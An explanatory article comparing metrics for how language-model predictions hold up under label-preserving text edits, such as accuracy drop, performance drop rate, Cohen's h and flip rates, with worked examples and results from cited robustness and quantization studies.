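# Measuring how well NLP predictions survive text perturbation: agreement statistics and accuracy drop

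## What a text-perturbation test records

Many tasks in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, involve choosing a label. For example, a program reads a film review and marks it positive or negative, or reads an exam question and picks one of four options. Real users write with typos, stray spaces and unexpected synonyms, and a program that labels texts by their meaning should give the same label despite these variations. Researchers call this property robustness. They measure it with text-perturbation tests, in which they alter texts without changing the meaning and compare a program's answers before and after.

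Researchers usually summarize how a model's predictions on the original and perturbed text compare with one number. This may be the drop in accuracy, the share of answers that changed, or an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which was developed to measure agreement between two human raters. The choice matters because a model can change hundreds of answers and lose almost no accuracy.

### The experiment

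The experimenter collects N texts, each with a correct label, and runs the model on them. She then makes one controlled change, the perturbation, to a copy of each text and runs the same model on the altered copies, which gives a pair of predictions for each text. Because she compares each text with its own altered copy, it doesn't matter that some texts are harder than others.

A classifier trained for a single task outputs a label directly, but a large language model generates text, so the experimenter needs a rule for turning its output into a label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model for the letter of its chosen option. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and takes the most probable one. Free-form output can also fall outside the list of labels. *The ICL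 Consistency Test* (2023), a benchmark for language models that learn a task from their prompt, excludes such outputs from the calculation.

The French benchmark that Yu and colleagues built is an example of this design. It has 4,200 items from seven tasks, each in an original, a lightly edited and a more heavily edited version. The edits drop apostrophes, strip accents or replace a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. Accent and typo edits change about 5% of the words in the light version and 10% in the heavy version, and apostrophe edits change half those percentages. The heavy version keeps every light edit and adds at least one more. Instructions, answer options and correct answers stay fixed, so the edit is the only difference between the inputs.

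There are many ways to alter a text. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 of them in 11 families, from swapped words and doubled spaces to whole-sentence paraphrases that another language model writes. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, had tried 14 character-level and word-level edits on an earlier generation of models. Some examples from the two papers:

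| Edit | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | Who was the first governor of Alaska? | Who was the firsdt governor of Alaska? |
| Synonyms | What precious stone is a form of pure carbon? | … valued rock … |
| Stretched letters | Which is a renewable resource? | Which isss aaaa renewable resource? |
| Confused word | Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation? | … off the following … |

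The last two rows are from Tran's list of recorded failures. The stretched letters changed a model's answer from "trees" to "aluminium", and the extra "f" changed another from the correct "wind" to "snow".

The comparison is meaningful only if the perturbation is label-preserving, which means the correct answer stays the same. (Inserting a "not", which Moradi and Samwald also tried, can change it.) Romanou and colleagues adopt this criterion and also require that the edit remove nothing a reader needs to answer the question. They had a language model judge samples of every perturbation and three expert annotators check the riskier kinds; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Tran used a stricter criterion, asking a language-model judge whether the two texts mean the same thing, and for word-level edits it judged that they did only 74% of the time. That figure comes from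 six hand-picked inputs, so it is weak evidence about any particular edit. But a synonym can slightly change a text's meaning without changing the answer to a science question, and only the answer matters when scoring a model against a fixed answer key.

### Altered texts and altered instructions

The input to a language model often has two parts: an instruction ("Classify this review as positive or negative") and the text it applies to. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) call these the prompt and the sample in *PromptRobust*, and they perturb only the prompt.

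Misspelling the instruction is a different experiment from misspelling the reviews. The instruction precedes every review, so one edit can spoil many answers, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The test also applies the same edit to all N reviews instead of trying a separate edit on each, and another typo in the instruction might have given quite a different result. Zhu and colleagues also search for the most damaging edits, so the losses they report are close to the worst case rather than typical of an ordinary typo.

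*The ICL Consistency Test* and *Mind the instructions* (2023) vary the set-up around the text. Both change one factor of the prompt at a time, such as whether the worked examples all carry the same label, and compute Cohen's kappa between the predictions before and after the change.

Titles don't reliably show which experiment a paper ran. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replace medical terms in the question with everyday words and leave any accompanying passage unchanged. Despite the word "prompt" in the title, this is a change to the text. A second condition puts a false health claim before the input. The correct answer stays the same, but the added misleading information makes this much more than a rewording.

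### Two tables from one set of pairs

In an invented example, two models classify 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. Models A and B both label 80% of the original reviews correctly and 78% of the altered ones. A loss of that size is realistic. Yu and colleagues measured losses of 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points across six models on their heavily edited texts, and Romanou and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5's loss from typos at roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

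The paired predictions fill two tables. One sets the predicted label before the perturbation against the predicted label after it, and makes no use of the correct answers:

| Label before | Model A: positive after | Model A: negative after | Model B: positive after | Model B: negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 490 | 10 | 360 | 140 |
| Negative | 10 | 490 | 140 | 360 |

Both models predict each label half the time, before and after perturbation, so each row and column in their tables adds up to 500. Dividing these totals by N gives the label shares, which statisticians call marginals.

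The other table sets right or wrong before against right or wrong after:

| Answer before | Model A: right after | Model A: wrong after | Model B: right after | Model B: wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 780 | 20 | 650 | 150 |
| Wrong | 0 | 200 | 130 | 70 |

The basic measures follow by counting.

*Accuracy drop* is accuracy on the original texts minus accuracy on the altered texts. Texts that are right both times or wrong both times cancel out, which leaves

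accuracy drop = (right-to-wrong − wrong-to-right) / N.

The accuracy drop is (20 − 0)/1,000 for Model A and (150 − 130)/1,000 for Model B, or 2 percentage points for each. Some researchers divide the drop by the original accuracy to get the performance drop rate (PDR), which here is 2/80, or 2.5%. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) reports one minus the PDR as its robustness score, which would be 0.975 for both models.

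*Flip rate* is the share of texts whose predicted label changes after perturbation. Model A changes 20 labels, a flip rate of 2%, and Model B changes 280, a flip rate of 28%.

*Raw agreement* is the share of texts whose label stays the same, or one minus the flip rate. It is 98% for Model A and 72% for Model B. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance.

Model B's pattern, in which newly wrong and newly correct answers almost cancel out, also appears in real data. Tran previews an unfinished study on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Swapping easily confused words ("of" for "off", "their" for "there") changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely moved any model's accuracy. The average loss was 0.85 points, a net loss of about ten correct answers over 1,172 questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*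 (2025) also reports changes in both directions, but with a substantial accuracy loss of 6 to 10 points.

The accuracies before and after a change limit how many items a model can get right both times. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the exact limits for a model before and after quantization, which stores its internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. The same algebra applies to original and altered text. The share of items that are right both times can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, and it can't fall below their sum minus one (or below zero). With accuracies of 80% and 78%, anything from 580 to 780 of the 1,000 reviews could be right both times. Model A is at the top of that range. At the bottom, 220 reviews would go from right to wrong, 200 would go from wrong to right, and none would be wrong both times. With two labels, a fall from 80% to 78% is therefore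 compatible with any flip rate between 2% and 42%.

### More than two labels

In the film-review example, the two tables give the same number of changes because there are only two labels. Any prediction that changes must therefore go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

This stops being true at three labels. One of the datasets that Zhao and Yang use asks for yes, no or maybe. If the correct answer is yes and a model moves from no to maybe, its label has flipped and it was wrong both times. The right-or-wrong table files that case under wrong-wrong, together with the cases in which the model repeated the same wrong answer. The number of label flips is therefore

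right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right + wrong-to-a-different-wrong,

and a paper that publishes only the flip rate and the accuracy drop leaves the reader with three unknowns and two equations.

Zhao and Yang report that, under false health claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both flip about 19.5% of their labels, but Qwen2.5-7B loses 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-nano loses 8. They conclude that Qwen2.5-7B more often switches between wrong labels. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it. With 300 items, Qwen2.5-7B made about 58 flips and had a net loss of 18 correct answers. That could mean 18 answers went from right to wrong and 40 switched between wrong labels. It could also mean 38 went from right to wrong, 20 went from wrong to right, and none switched between wrong labels. Telling these cases apart would require the counts of each kind of flip.

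### Words and symbols that vary between papers

"Flip" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Zhao and Yang count any change of label, out of all items, and that is the sense of "flip rate" used above. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tests models on 677 pairs of maths problems with changed names or number formats, counts a pair as a flip only when the model is right before and wrong after. Yu and colleagues also count only right-to-wrong changes, and divide by the items that the model first got right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports two conditional rates under the name, one for right answers that break and one for wrong answers that recover, and takes the majority answer over several paraphrases as the "after". Applied to the running example, with one altered copy per review, these definitions give very different figures:

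| What counts as a flip | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of label, out of all texts | 2% | 28% |
| Right to wrong, out of all texts | 2% | 15% |
| Right to wrong, out of texts first labelled correctly | 2.5% | 18.75% |
| Wrong to right, out of texts first labelled wrongly | 0% | 65% |

A reader who meets a flip rate of 15% in one paper and 28% in another may be looking at the same behaviour.

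*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) uses the letter kappa for the share of correctly classified sentences that become misclassified when a given word replaces some word in the sentence. A high value means the word is useful to an attacker. This measure is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, where a high value means that two sets of predictions agree.

Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes it as a robustness measure alongside PDR. Here, h is about 0.05 for both Model A and Model B because it depends only on accuracy before and after perturbation.

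## The case for measuring lost accuracy

People who use a text classifier want correct answers. On this view, a robust model keeps giving correct answers when the text changes, and the obvious way to measure failure is to count the ones it loses. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, apply this to a classifier that labels medical papers by type of study, such as randomized controlled trial. They define robustness as the classifier's ability to "preserve correct predictions" when the medical topic changes. They test this by replacing diseases and drugs with others, for example changing a sentence about diet and colorectal cancer to one about diet and bladder cancer. Researchers use such labels to find trials when they review the evidence for a treatment, and a classifier that misses a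 trial both before and after the swap is consistent but doesn't help them find it.

Accuracy can also be used when an edit should change the answer. Moradi and Samwald call a system robust if it performs "consistently well", which includes changing its output when the correct answer changes. When adding "not" reversed the sentiment of a film review, they updated the label and scored the model against it. BERT, a widely used language model of the time, got 92.2% of the original reviews right and 84.6% of the negated set. A model that never changed its labels would have a perfect agreement score, but it would misclassify every reversed review whose original it had classified correctly.

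### Robustness as a difference of accuracies

In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) define robustness as accuracy on the perturbed test texts minus accuracy on the original ones. The result is usually negative, and a lower value means a less robust model. They calculated it for four models and eight kinds of noise, including keyboard typos, doubled punctuation and shuffled words. Models tended to lose the most accuracy under the kinds of noise they most easily learned to detect.

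Moradi and Samwald reported absolute decreases in the same year, and their figures show why a drop is hard to interpret without the accuracies themselves. One of their tasks was to sort questions by the type of answer needed. With one character-level edit per question, RoBERTa lost 17.1 points on average, falling from 93.1% to about 76%. ELMo, an older model that builds its representations of words from characters, lost 8.8 points, falling from 84.8% to about 76%. Judged by the drop alone, ELMo is about twice as robust, but a user with misspelled questions would get about as many right answers from either model, and a user with clean questions would get more from RoBERTa. A smaller drop isn't by itself a reason to choose a model if the goal is to get right answers.

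### Four ways to express the loss

In the formulas below, *a* is accuracy on the original texts and *b* is accuracy on the perturbed texts.

**Absolute drop** = a − b

The absolute drop in accuracy translates directly into a number of lost correct answers. Its weakness is that it can't exceed the model's starting accuracy, so a model that starts at 30% can drop by at most 30 points, however much typos affect its predictions.

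**Performance drop rate (PDR)** = (a − b) / a = 1 − b/a

Zhu and colleagues introduced PDR because they doubted that absolute drops were comparable. Their 13 datasets used different scoring scales, including one for translation quality, and models began from very different scores. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) uses PDR only on classification accuracy, to compare methods of protecting a model against altered instructions.

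**Attack success rate (ASR)** = right-to-wrong / right before

ASR comes from adversarial testing, in which a program searches for an edit that makes the model fail. One such program, TextFooler, removes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls, then replaces the most influential words with similar ones until the prediction changes. ASR usually excludes texts that the model already gets wrong. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that including them would let the model's accuracy on clean text confound the result.

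Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, provide a small example. They gave BERT 100 sentences to classify as positive or negative. It got 48 right, and TextFooler broke 45 of those, which makes the ASR 45/48, or 93.75%. Accuracy fell to 3%, so PDR is 1 − 3/48, which is also 93.75%. (An accuracy of 48% is no better than guessing between two labels, so the example illustrates the arithmetic better than it describes BERT.)

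ASR and PDR match here because the attack skipped the 52 wrong answers, which therefore had no chance to recover. When the experimenter alters every text, some wrong answers become right, and the relation is

PDR = ASR − (wrong-to-right / right before).

In the film-review example, Model B loses 150 of its 800 right answers, an ASR of 18.75%. It also gains 130, which is 16.25% of 800, and subtracting this from the ASR gives a PDR of 2.5%. Model A gains none, so its ASR and PDR are both 2.5%.

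Papers use the name "attack success rate" for different formulas. Gidatkar and colleagues also give a version that divides by all the texts, which would give 45% for the same attack. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the name for the plain difference between the two accuracies. *SemRoDe* (2024) uses the usual denominator, but calls accuracy under attack the most crucial metric. That metric fits better than any success rate with the view that users need right answers.

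**Cohen's h** = 2 arcsin √b − 2 arcsin √a

With accuracies written as proportions and angles in radians, h ranges from −π to π and is negative when accuracy falls. Dividing h by π normalizes it to the range −1 to 1. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the same change in accuracy changes h more there than near 50%.

### The objections to PDR

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, by Ackerman and colleagues, proposes h for ordinary variations such as typos, stray spaces and paraphrases. These variations aren't designed to make the model fail, so they can change answers from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. For each question, the paper compares the model's score on the original wording with its average score on several variants. It then averages the results over all questions.

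In one of their examples, Llama2-chat was asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and it wrongly answered "yes". It correctly answered "no" to two of five variants, one without the question mark and one in all capitals, so its score rose from 0 to 0.4. The normalized h is about 0.44, but PDR is undefined because it divides by the original score, which is 0. Researchers who average PDR over questions have to leave out such improvements, so the average overstates the accuracy drop.

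PDR also treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%. In an average, one such gain would cancel out eight such losses. With h, the two changes have the same magnitude, about 1.57, and opposite signs.

This has happened in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna on instructions they had altered to mislead another model, T5-large. For one kind of attack, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. PDR can't exceed 1, so a spread that wide must come from some very large negative values, presumably where Vicuna's original score was close to zero.

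However, the two objections apply to different versions of PDR. Undefined values are mainly a problem when PDR is calculated for each question. Zhu and colleagues add up the scores over a whole dataset before dividing, so their denominator is zero only if the model gets everything wrong. Lopsided averages are mainly a problem when PDR is calculated for each dataset, because a single question scored right or wrong always starts at 0 or 1 and so can't rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

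The case for h itself rests on a comparison between two falls of the same size:

| Accuracy | Absolute drop | PDR | Size of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | 20 points | 20% | 0.93 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 20 points | 25% | 0.44 |

Accuracy drops by 20 points in both rows. The second drop is larger by PDR, because the model started at a lower accuracy, but the first is more than twice as large by h. This is because chance variation in a proportion shrinks as the proportion approaches 0 or 1, so a 20-point drop from 100% is easier to detect than one from 80%. By h, a model that starts at 80% would have to fall to about 36% to match a drop from 100% to 80%.

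Ackerman and colleagues count this as an advantage. Statisticians already have rules of thumb for h, with 0.2 as the start of a "small" difference, 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large", and an experimenter can use them to decide when to call a model fragile. But h reflects how clearly a difference stands out rather than how much it harms the user, who loses 20 right answers in every 100 either way.

### When the formula reverses the ranking

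The choice of formula can decide which of two models looks more robust. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) produced 4,473 altered versions of 100 school maths problems at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of four models on the original problems and at the hardest level, and the three measures calculated from these figures.

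| Model | Original | Hardest level | Absolute drop | PDR | Size of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 33 points | 34% | 0.98 |
| phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.41 | 31 points | 43% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.46 | 48 points | 51% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.41 | 48 points | 54% | 1.08 |

o4-mini does slightly worse than phi4-mini on absolute drop and much worse on h, but phi4-mini does clearly worse on PDR. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tie on absolute drop, while PDR and h rank them in opposite orders. Regardless of these rankings, o4-mini gives the most correct answers at the hardest level.

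Golsefid prefers a relative measure. The paper defines a model's "collapse point" as the first severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of its original value, which is the same as a PDR above 20%. A ratio makes sense for comparing models of different ability, which is the paper's purpose, but someone who wants to know how many extra errors to expect from a particular model needs the absolute drop.

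Rewording alone doesn't explain these falls. The hardest level contains questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem instead of calculating an answer. The three commercial models pointed it out only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 47% for phi4-mini. Other items at this level include forceful instructions that contradict the task.

For milder changes, Golsefid reports a weighted accuracy, in which heavily altered items count for more. On paraphrases, o4-mini scored 0.965, down from 0.980 on the originals, and phi4-mini scored 0.685, down from 0.723. On misspelled and corrupted text, phi4-mini fell to 0.472 and o4-mini didn't fall at all. In both cases o4-mini is the more robust model, whether measured by absolute drop or PDR. The two measures' conflicting rankings at the hardest level therefore seem to come from phi4-mini's better results on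 unanswerable questions, which have little to do with robustness to wording.

### The need for correct labels

All four measures need a correct label for every text, and the label must still be correct after the edit. For the riskier edits, Moradi and Samwald found that an annotator needed about a minute per text to check this, so they stopped at 200 samples per dataset for each type of edit.

Twenty people also judged a sample of the altered texts. For edits that should be harmless, such as typos and repeated words, they found 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negations and changed word order, only 39% of the texts still made sense and fitted the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

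Adversarial programs also produce many bad texts, because they search for any edit that makes the model fail. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a robustness benchmark, human annotators checked the output of existing attack methods. They filtered out more than 85% of the examples from most methods, because the edit changed the meaning or made the text so ambiguous that the annotators disagreed. After filtering, no method had a success rate above 11%.

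In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that between 96% and 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed didn't preserve the meaning of the text. They concluded that BERT was much more robust than the attack literature suggested. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one but the label stays "positive", a model that correctly classifies the new text is marked wrong. Their estimate covers changes of meaning rather than label, so the share of wrong labels may be considerably lower.

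Measures of agreement have the same problem with edits that change the correct answer, since they would count a justified change of label as a failure. But they don't need an answer key, so an experimenter can calculate a flip rate on a company's unlabelled customer emails if she knows that the edits should leave the answers the same. She would have to pay someone to label those emails before she could calculate an accuracy drop. However, if an edit then changed the correct answer, she could update the label and keep the text in the test.

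### Gains and losses that cancel out

The main weakness of measuring lost accuracy is that newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Model B lost 150 right answers but gained 130, so its absolute drop, PDR and h are the same as Model A's.

Attack success rate separates the two models because it ignores gains. Ackerman and colleagues offer another remedy, which is to take the absolute value of each question's h before averaging. If each review has one altered copy, the normalized h for a review is −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary average is then −0.02 for both models, which is the accuracy drop with its sign reversed. The average of the absolute values is 0.02 for Model A and 0.28 for Model B. This is the share of reviews that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so it counts Model B's 130 corrected answers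 as failures of robustness.

A defender of accuracy can reply that those 130 answers are worth having. Someone who submits each of 1,000 misspelled reviews once gets 780 correct labels from either model and has no reason to prefer Model A. The difference between the models matters to a user who needs particular reviews to stay correct, or who submits the same review twice with different spelling and expects the same label.

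## The case for counting changed predictions

If someone asks a model the same question twice, with a typo the second time, and gets two different answers, they can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct answer. On this view, such a model is unreliable even if its accuracy over many questions stays the same, because a person who loses a right answer gains nothing when someone else's wrong answer becomes right.

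Every flip under a label-preserving perturbation involves at least one wrong answer, so the number of flips is a minimum for the total number of wrong answers before and after perturbation. Model B flips on 280 of the 1,000 film reviews (28%), so at least 280 of its 2,000 answers are wrong. An experimenter can calculate this minimum from unlabelled reviews. The true number is 420. Model A also gives 420 wrong answers, but it flips on only 20 reviews (2%), which gives a minimum of only 20, so a low flip count doesn't prove that a model's answers are correct.

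### How many flips an accuracy drop can hide

Many papers report only accuracy before and after the perturbation. The limits on how many items a model can get right both times also limit how many can change between right and wrong. Let *a* and *b* be the two accuracies and *c* the share of items that are right both times. Then *a − c* of the items go from right to wrong and *b − c* go from wrong to right, so

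share that changes between right and wrong = a + b − 2c.

The two accuracies keep *c* between *a + b − 1* (or zero, if that is negative) and the lower of the two. How wide a range this leaves for the changes depends heavily on how accurate the model is:

| Accuracy before and after | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| 98% and 96% | 2% | 6% |
| 80% and 78% | 2% | 42% |
| 60% and 58% | 2% | 82% |
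| 50% and 48% | 2% | 98% |

The accuracy drop gives a good idea of how many answers changed when a model scores 98%, because few wrong answers can become right and offset new errors, but it gives almost no idea when a model scores 50%. For a model that scores 80% before perturbation and 78% after, the upper limit of 42% also holds for label flips when there are more than two labels, because at least 58% of the items are right both times and so keep the same label.

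*The Illusion of Equivalency* reports a case in which far more predictions changed than the minimum implied by the accuracy scores. On Winogrande, a test in which the model picks one of two nouns that a sentence could refer to, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after compression to six bits per number. But it got only 29.4% of the questions right both times, so about 45% of its answers changed, close to the 50% expected between two series of coin tosses.

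That figure may exaggerate the effect of compression. In the same experiments, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% on ARC's science questions at eight bits, the mildest compression, then barely changed between eight bits and four. This suggests that the runs of the original and compressed models also differed in some other way.

The paper also makes a mistake when it converts its results into flips. Mistral-7B scored 80.8% on ARC before compression and 71.0% after, and it answered 68.2% of the questions correctly both times. The paper subtracts 68.2% from 100% and reports a flip rate of 31.8%. By the formula above, only 15.4% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The other 16.4% were wrong both times, so the 31.8% figure is correct only if the model switched to a different wrong answer on every one of them.

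### Similar flip rates with different losses

Zhao and Yang's public-health study used 100 items from each of three datasets: biomedical research questions, medical-exam questions with four options, and tweets to classify by attitude toward COVID-19 vaccines. They included a warning with each false health claim that the evidence didn't support it. They tested four small models at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output, so that random sampling wouldn't also change predictions.

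Under the false claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano each flipped about 58 labels, but Qwen2.5-7B had a net loss of 18 right answers and GPT-4.1-nano a net loss of 24. Zhao and Yang put the difference down to Qwen2.5-7B switching more often between wrong labels, but it may instead have corrected more of its wrong answers. If *w* is the number of answers that a model corrected, the other counts follow:

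| Type of flip | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | w | w |
| Right to wrong | 18 + w | 24 + w |
| Wrong to a different wrong label | 40 − 2w | 34 − 2w |

If both models corrected the same number of answers (*w*), Qwen2.5-7B made six more switches between wrong labels than GPT-4.1-nano, and Zhao and Yang are right. If Qwen2.5-7B corrected three more answers than GPT-4.1-nano, both models made the same number of switches between wrong labels. If it corrected four or more extra answers, GPT-4.1-nano made more of these switches.

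Qwen2.5-7B gained two points on the exam questions, so at least two of its wrong answers there became right. GPT-4.1-nano lost accuracy on all three datasets and may not have corrected any answers. These results make the alternative plausible but don't establish it. Publishing any one of the table's three counts for each model would settle the matter, because the other two could then be calculated from the flip rate and the accuracy drop. A difference of six lost answers out of 300 is also small enough to be chance.

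In the same study, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy stayed at 66% when Zhao and Yang replaced medical terms with everyday words. It lost two points on the research questions and gained one on each of the other datasets, so at least four answers changed. The flip rate was therefore above zero even though the accuracy drop was zero.

### Flips on misspelled French

Yu and colleagues publish the counts missing from the public-health study. The table gives their results for heavily edited French texts, as percentages of 3,360 test items. The column for switches between wrong answers was calculated by subtraction.

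| Model | All flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.89 | 3.42 | 1.64 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.91 | 2.68 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.49 | 2.35 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.52 | 5.30 | 3.96 | 2.26 | 1.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.67 | 3.45 | 2.29 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.36 | 2.68 | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

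Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B show the same pattern as Models A and B, but less strongly. Their accuracy drops are almost equal, but Gemma-3-4B changes more than twice as many answers. Which model ranks last also depends on the measure. Qwen3-8B loses the most accuracy, but Gemma-3-4B changes its answers about twice as often.

Even correcting the spelling changes predictions. Yu and colleagues ran the edited texts through a spelling and grammar checker before giving them to the models again. On the lightly edited texts, this turned 93 of Gemma-3-4B's wrong answers right and 92 of its right answers wrong. Someone looking only at accuracy would see a gain of one correct answer and might conclude that the checker had almost no effect.

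### Why some answers flip and others don't

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability and outputs the most probable one. A small edit to the text usually shifts these probabilities a little. If the top two answers have probabilities of 41% and 39%, moving slightly more than one percentage point from the first to the second changes the prediction. If they have 90% and 5%, it would take a shift of more than 42.5 points.

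Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model first got right and divided them into four equal groups by the gap between the model's top two probabilities. The group with the smallest gaps contained 73% to 97% of the right-to-wrong flips under light edits, depending on the model, and 63% to 94% under heavy edits. If the gap made no difference, each group would contain about 25%.

In one of their examples, the task is to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, 300, after the light edit removed some accents, but the probability it gave that answer changed. It switched to a wrong option under the heavy edit.

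They also tested deleting the edited words instead of misspelling them. Across all the questions, the models favoured the correct answer more strongly with the misspelled words than without them, so a misspelled word still carried useful information. But on the questions where Gemma-3-4B went from right to wrong, deleting the words worked better than misspelling them, possibly because the model treated the misspelled words as other words. However, these questions were chosen because the model failed on the misspelled version, which biases the comparison against misspelling.

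Flips are concentrated in close decisions, which can be an argument for or against counting them. A flip is useful to someone who relies on individual answers because it identifies an answer that scored barely higher than an alternative. But the flip rate therefore depends on how many close decisions a test contains, as well as on how much the edits disturb the model. An edit that lowers the probability of the top answer from 95% to 60% doesn't count as a flip, while one that lowers it from 41% to 39% may.

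### Flips when the model changes

Engineers faced the same problem when they replaced one model with another. The model changes instead of the input, but the result is still a pair of predictions for each input. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences were evenly split, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on another 5.2%.

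Yan and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a *negative flip* and a change from wrong to right a *positive flip*. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all items with a negative flip, which is 2% for Model A and 15% for Model B. They want an update to avoid negative flips but welcome positive ones. Counting only negative flips addresses the complaint that a flip rate penalizes corrections, but it requires an answer key.

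Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to text classifiers. In software engineering, a "regression" is something that worked before an update and fails after it. Retraining BERT with only a different random seed produced negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. Replacing it with a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points on QQP, a task of recognizing questions with the same meaning. But 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong, about eight times the gain, so the larger model must have corrected about 3.2%.

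The negative flip rate has a limitation of its own. Every negative flip is an error by the new model, so the rate can't exceed that model's error rate, and an accurate model will tend to have a low rate simply because it makes few errors. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, introduced *negative flip impact* to allow for this:

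negative flip impact = negative flip rate / error rate of the new model.

It gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model didn't make. Their experiments with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, show why this matters. They trained the same parser twice with different random seeds and scored it both on complete sentences and on the link from each word to the word it depends on:

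| What counts as an item | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Negative flip impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 63.9% | 3.67% | 10.2% |
| Single word | 91.8% | 1.55% | 18.8% |

The negative flip rate is higher for sentences, mainly because the parser gets a much larger share of sentences wrong than of words. But nearly one in five of the new parser's word errors is on a word the old parser got right, compared with one in ten of its sentence errors. In other updates that Cai and colleagues tested, up to 29% of the new model's errors were ones the old model hadn't made.

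The formula also works for a perturbation if the altered texts take the place of the new model. Each film-review model gets 220 altered reviews wrong. Of these errors, 20 are new for Model A, an impact of 9%, and 150 are new for Model B, an impact of 68%. Attack success rate uses the same 20 and 150 but divides them by the 800 reviews that each model got right before the alteration.

### Compression and the balance of gains and losses

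Researchers who compress language models usually check that accuracy stays about the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test, because a compressed model should behave like the original, including on questions that aren't in the benchmark. They tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

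Their measure, "flips", leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. They argue that users may care less about those changes, and that on free-form tasks two models rarely produce the same wrong output word for word, so counting every difference would inflate the measure. The second argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice tasks, where including wrong-to-wrong changes would raise the figures by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and by 43% on MMLU.

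It is surprising that gains and losses are nearly equal, because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes may become a different wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the model's top two probabilities. On MMLU, Llama2-70b had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One four-bit compression method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. They add that a wrong answer that changes becomes correct more often than it would if the new answer were chosen at random, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

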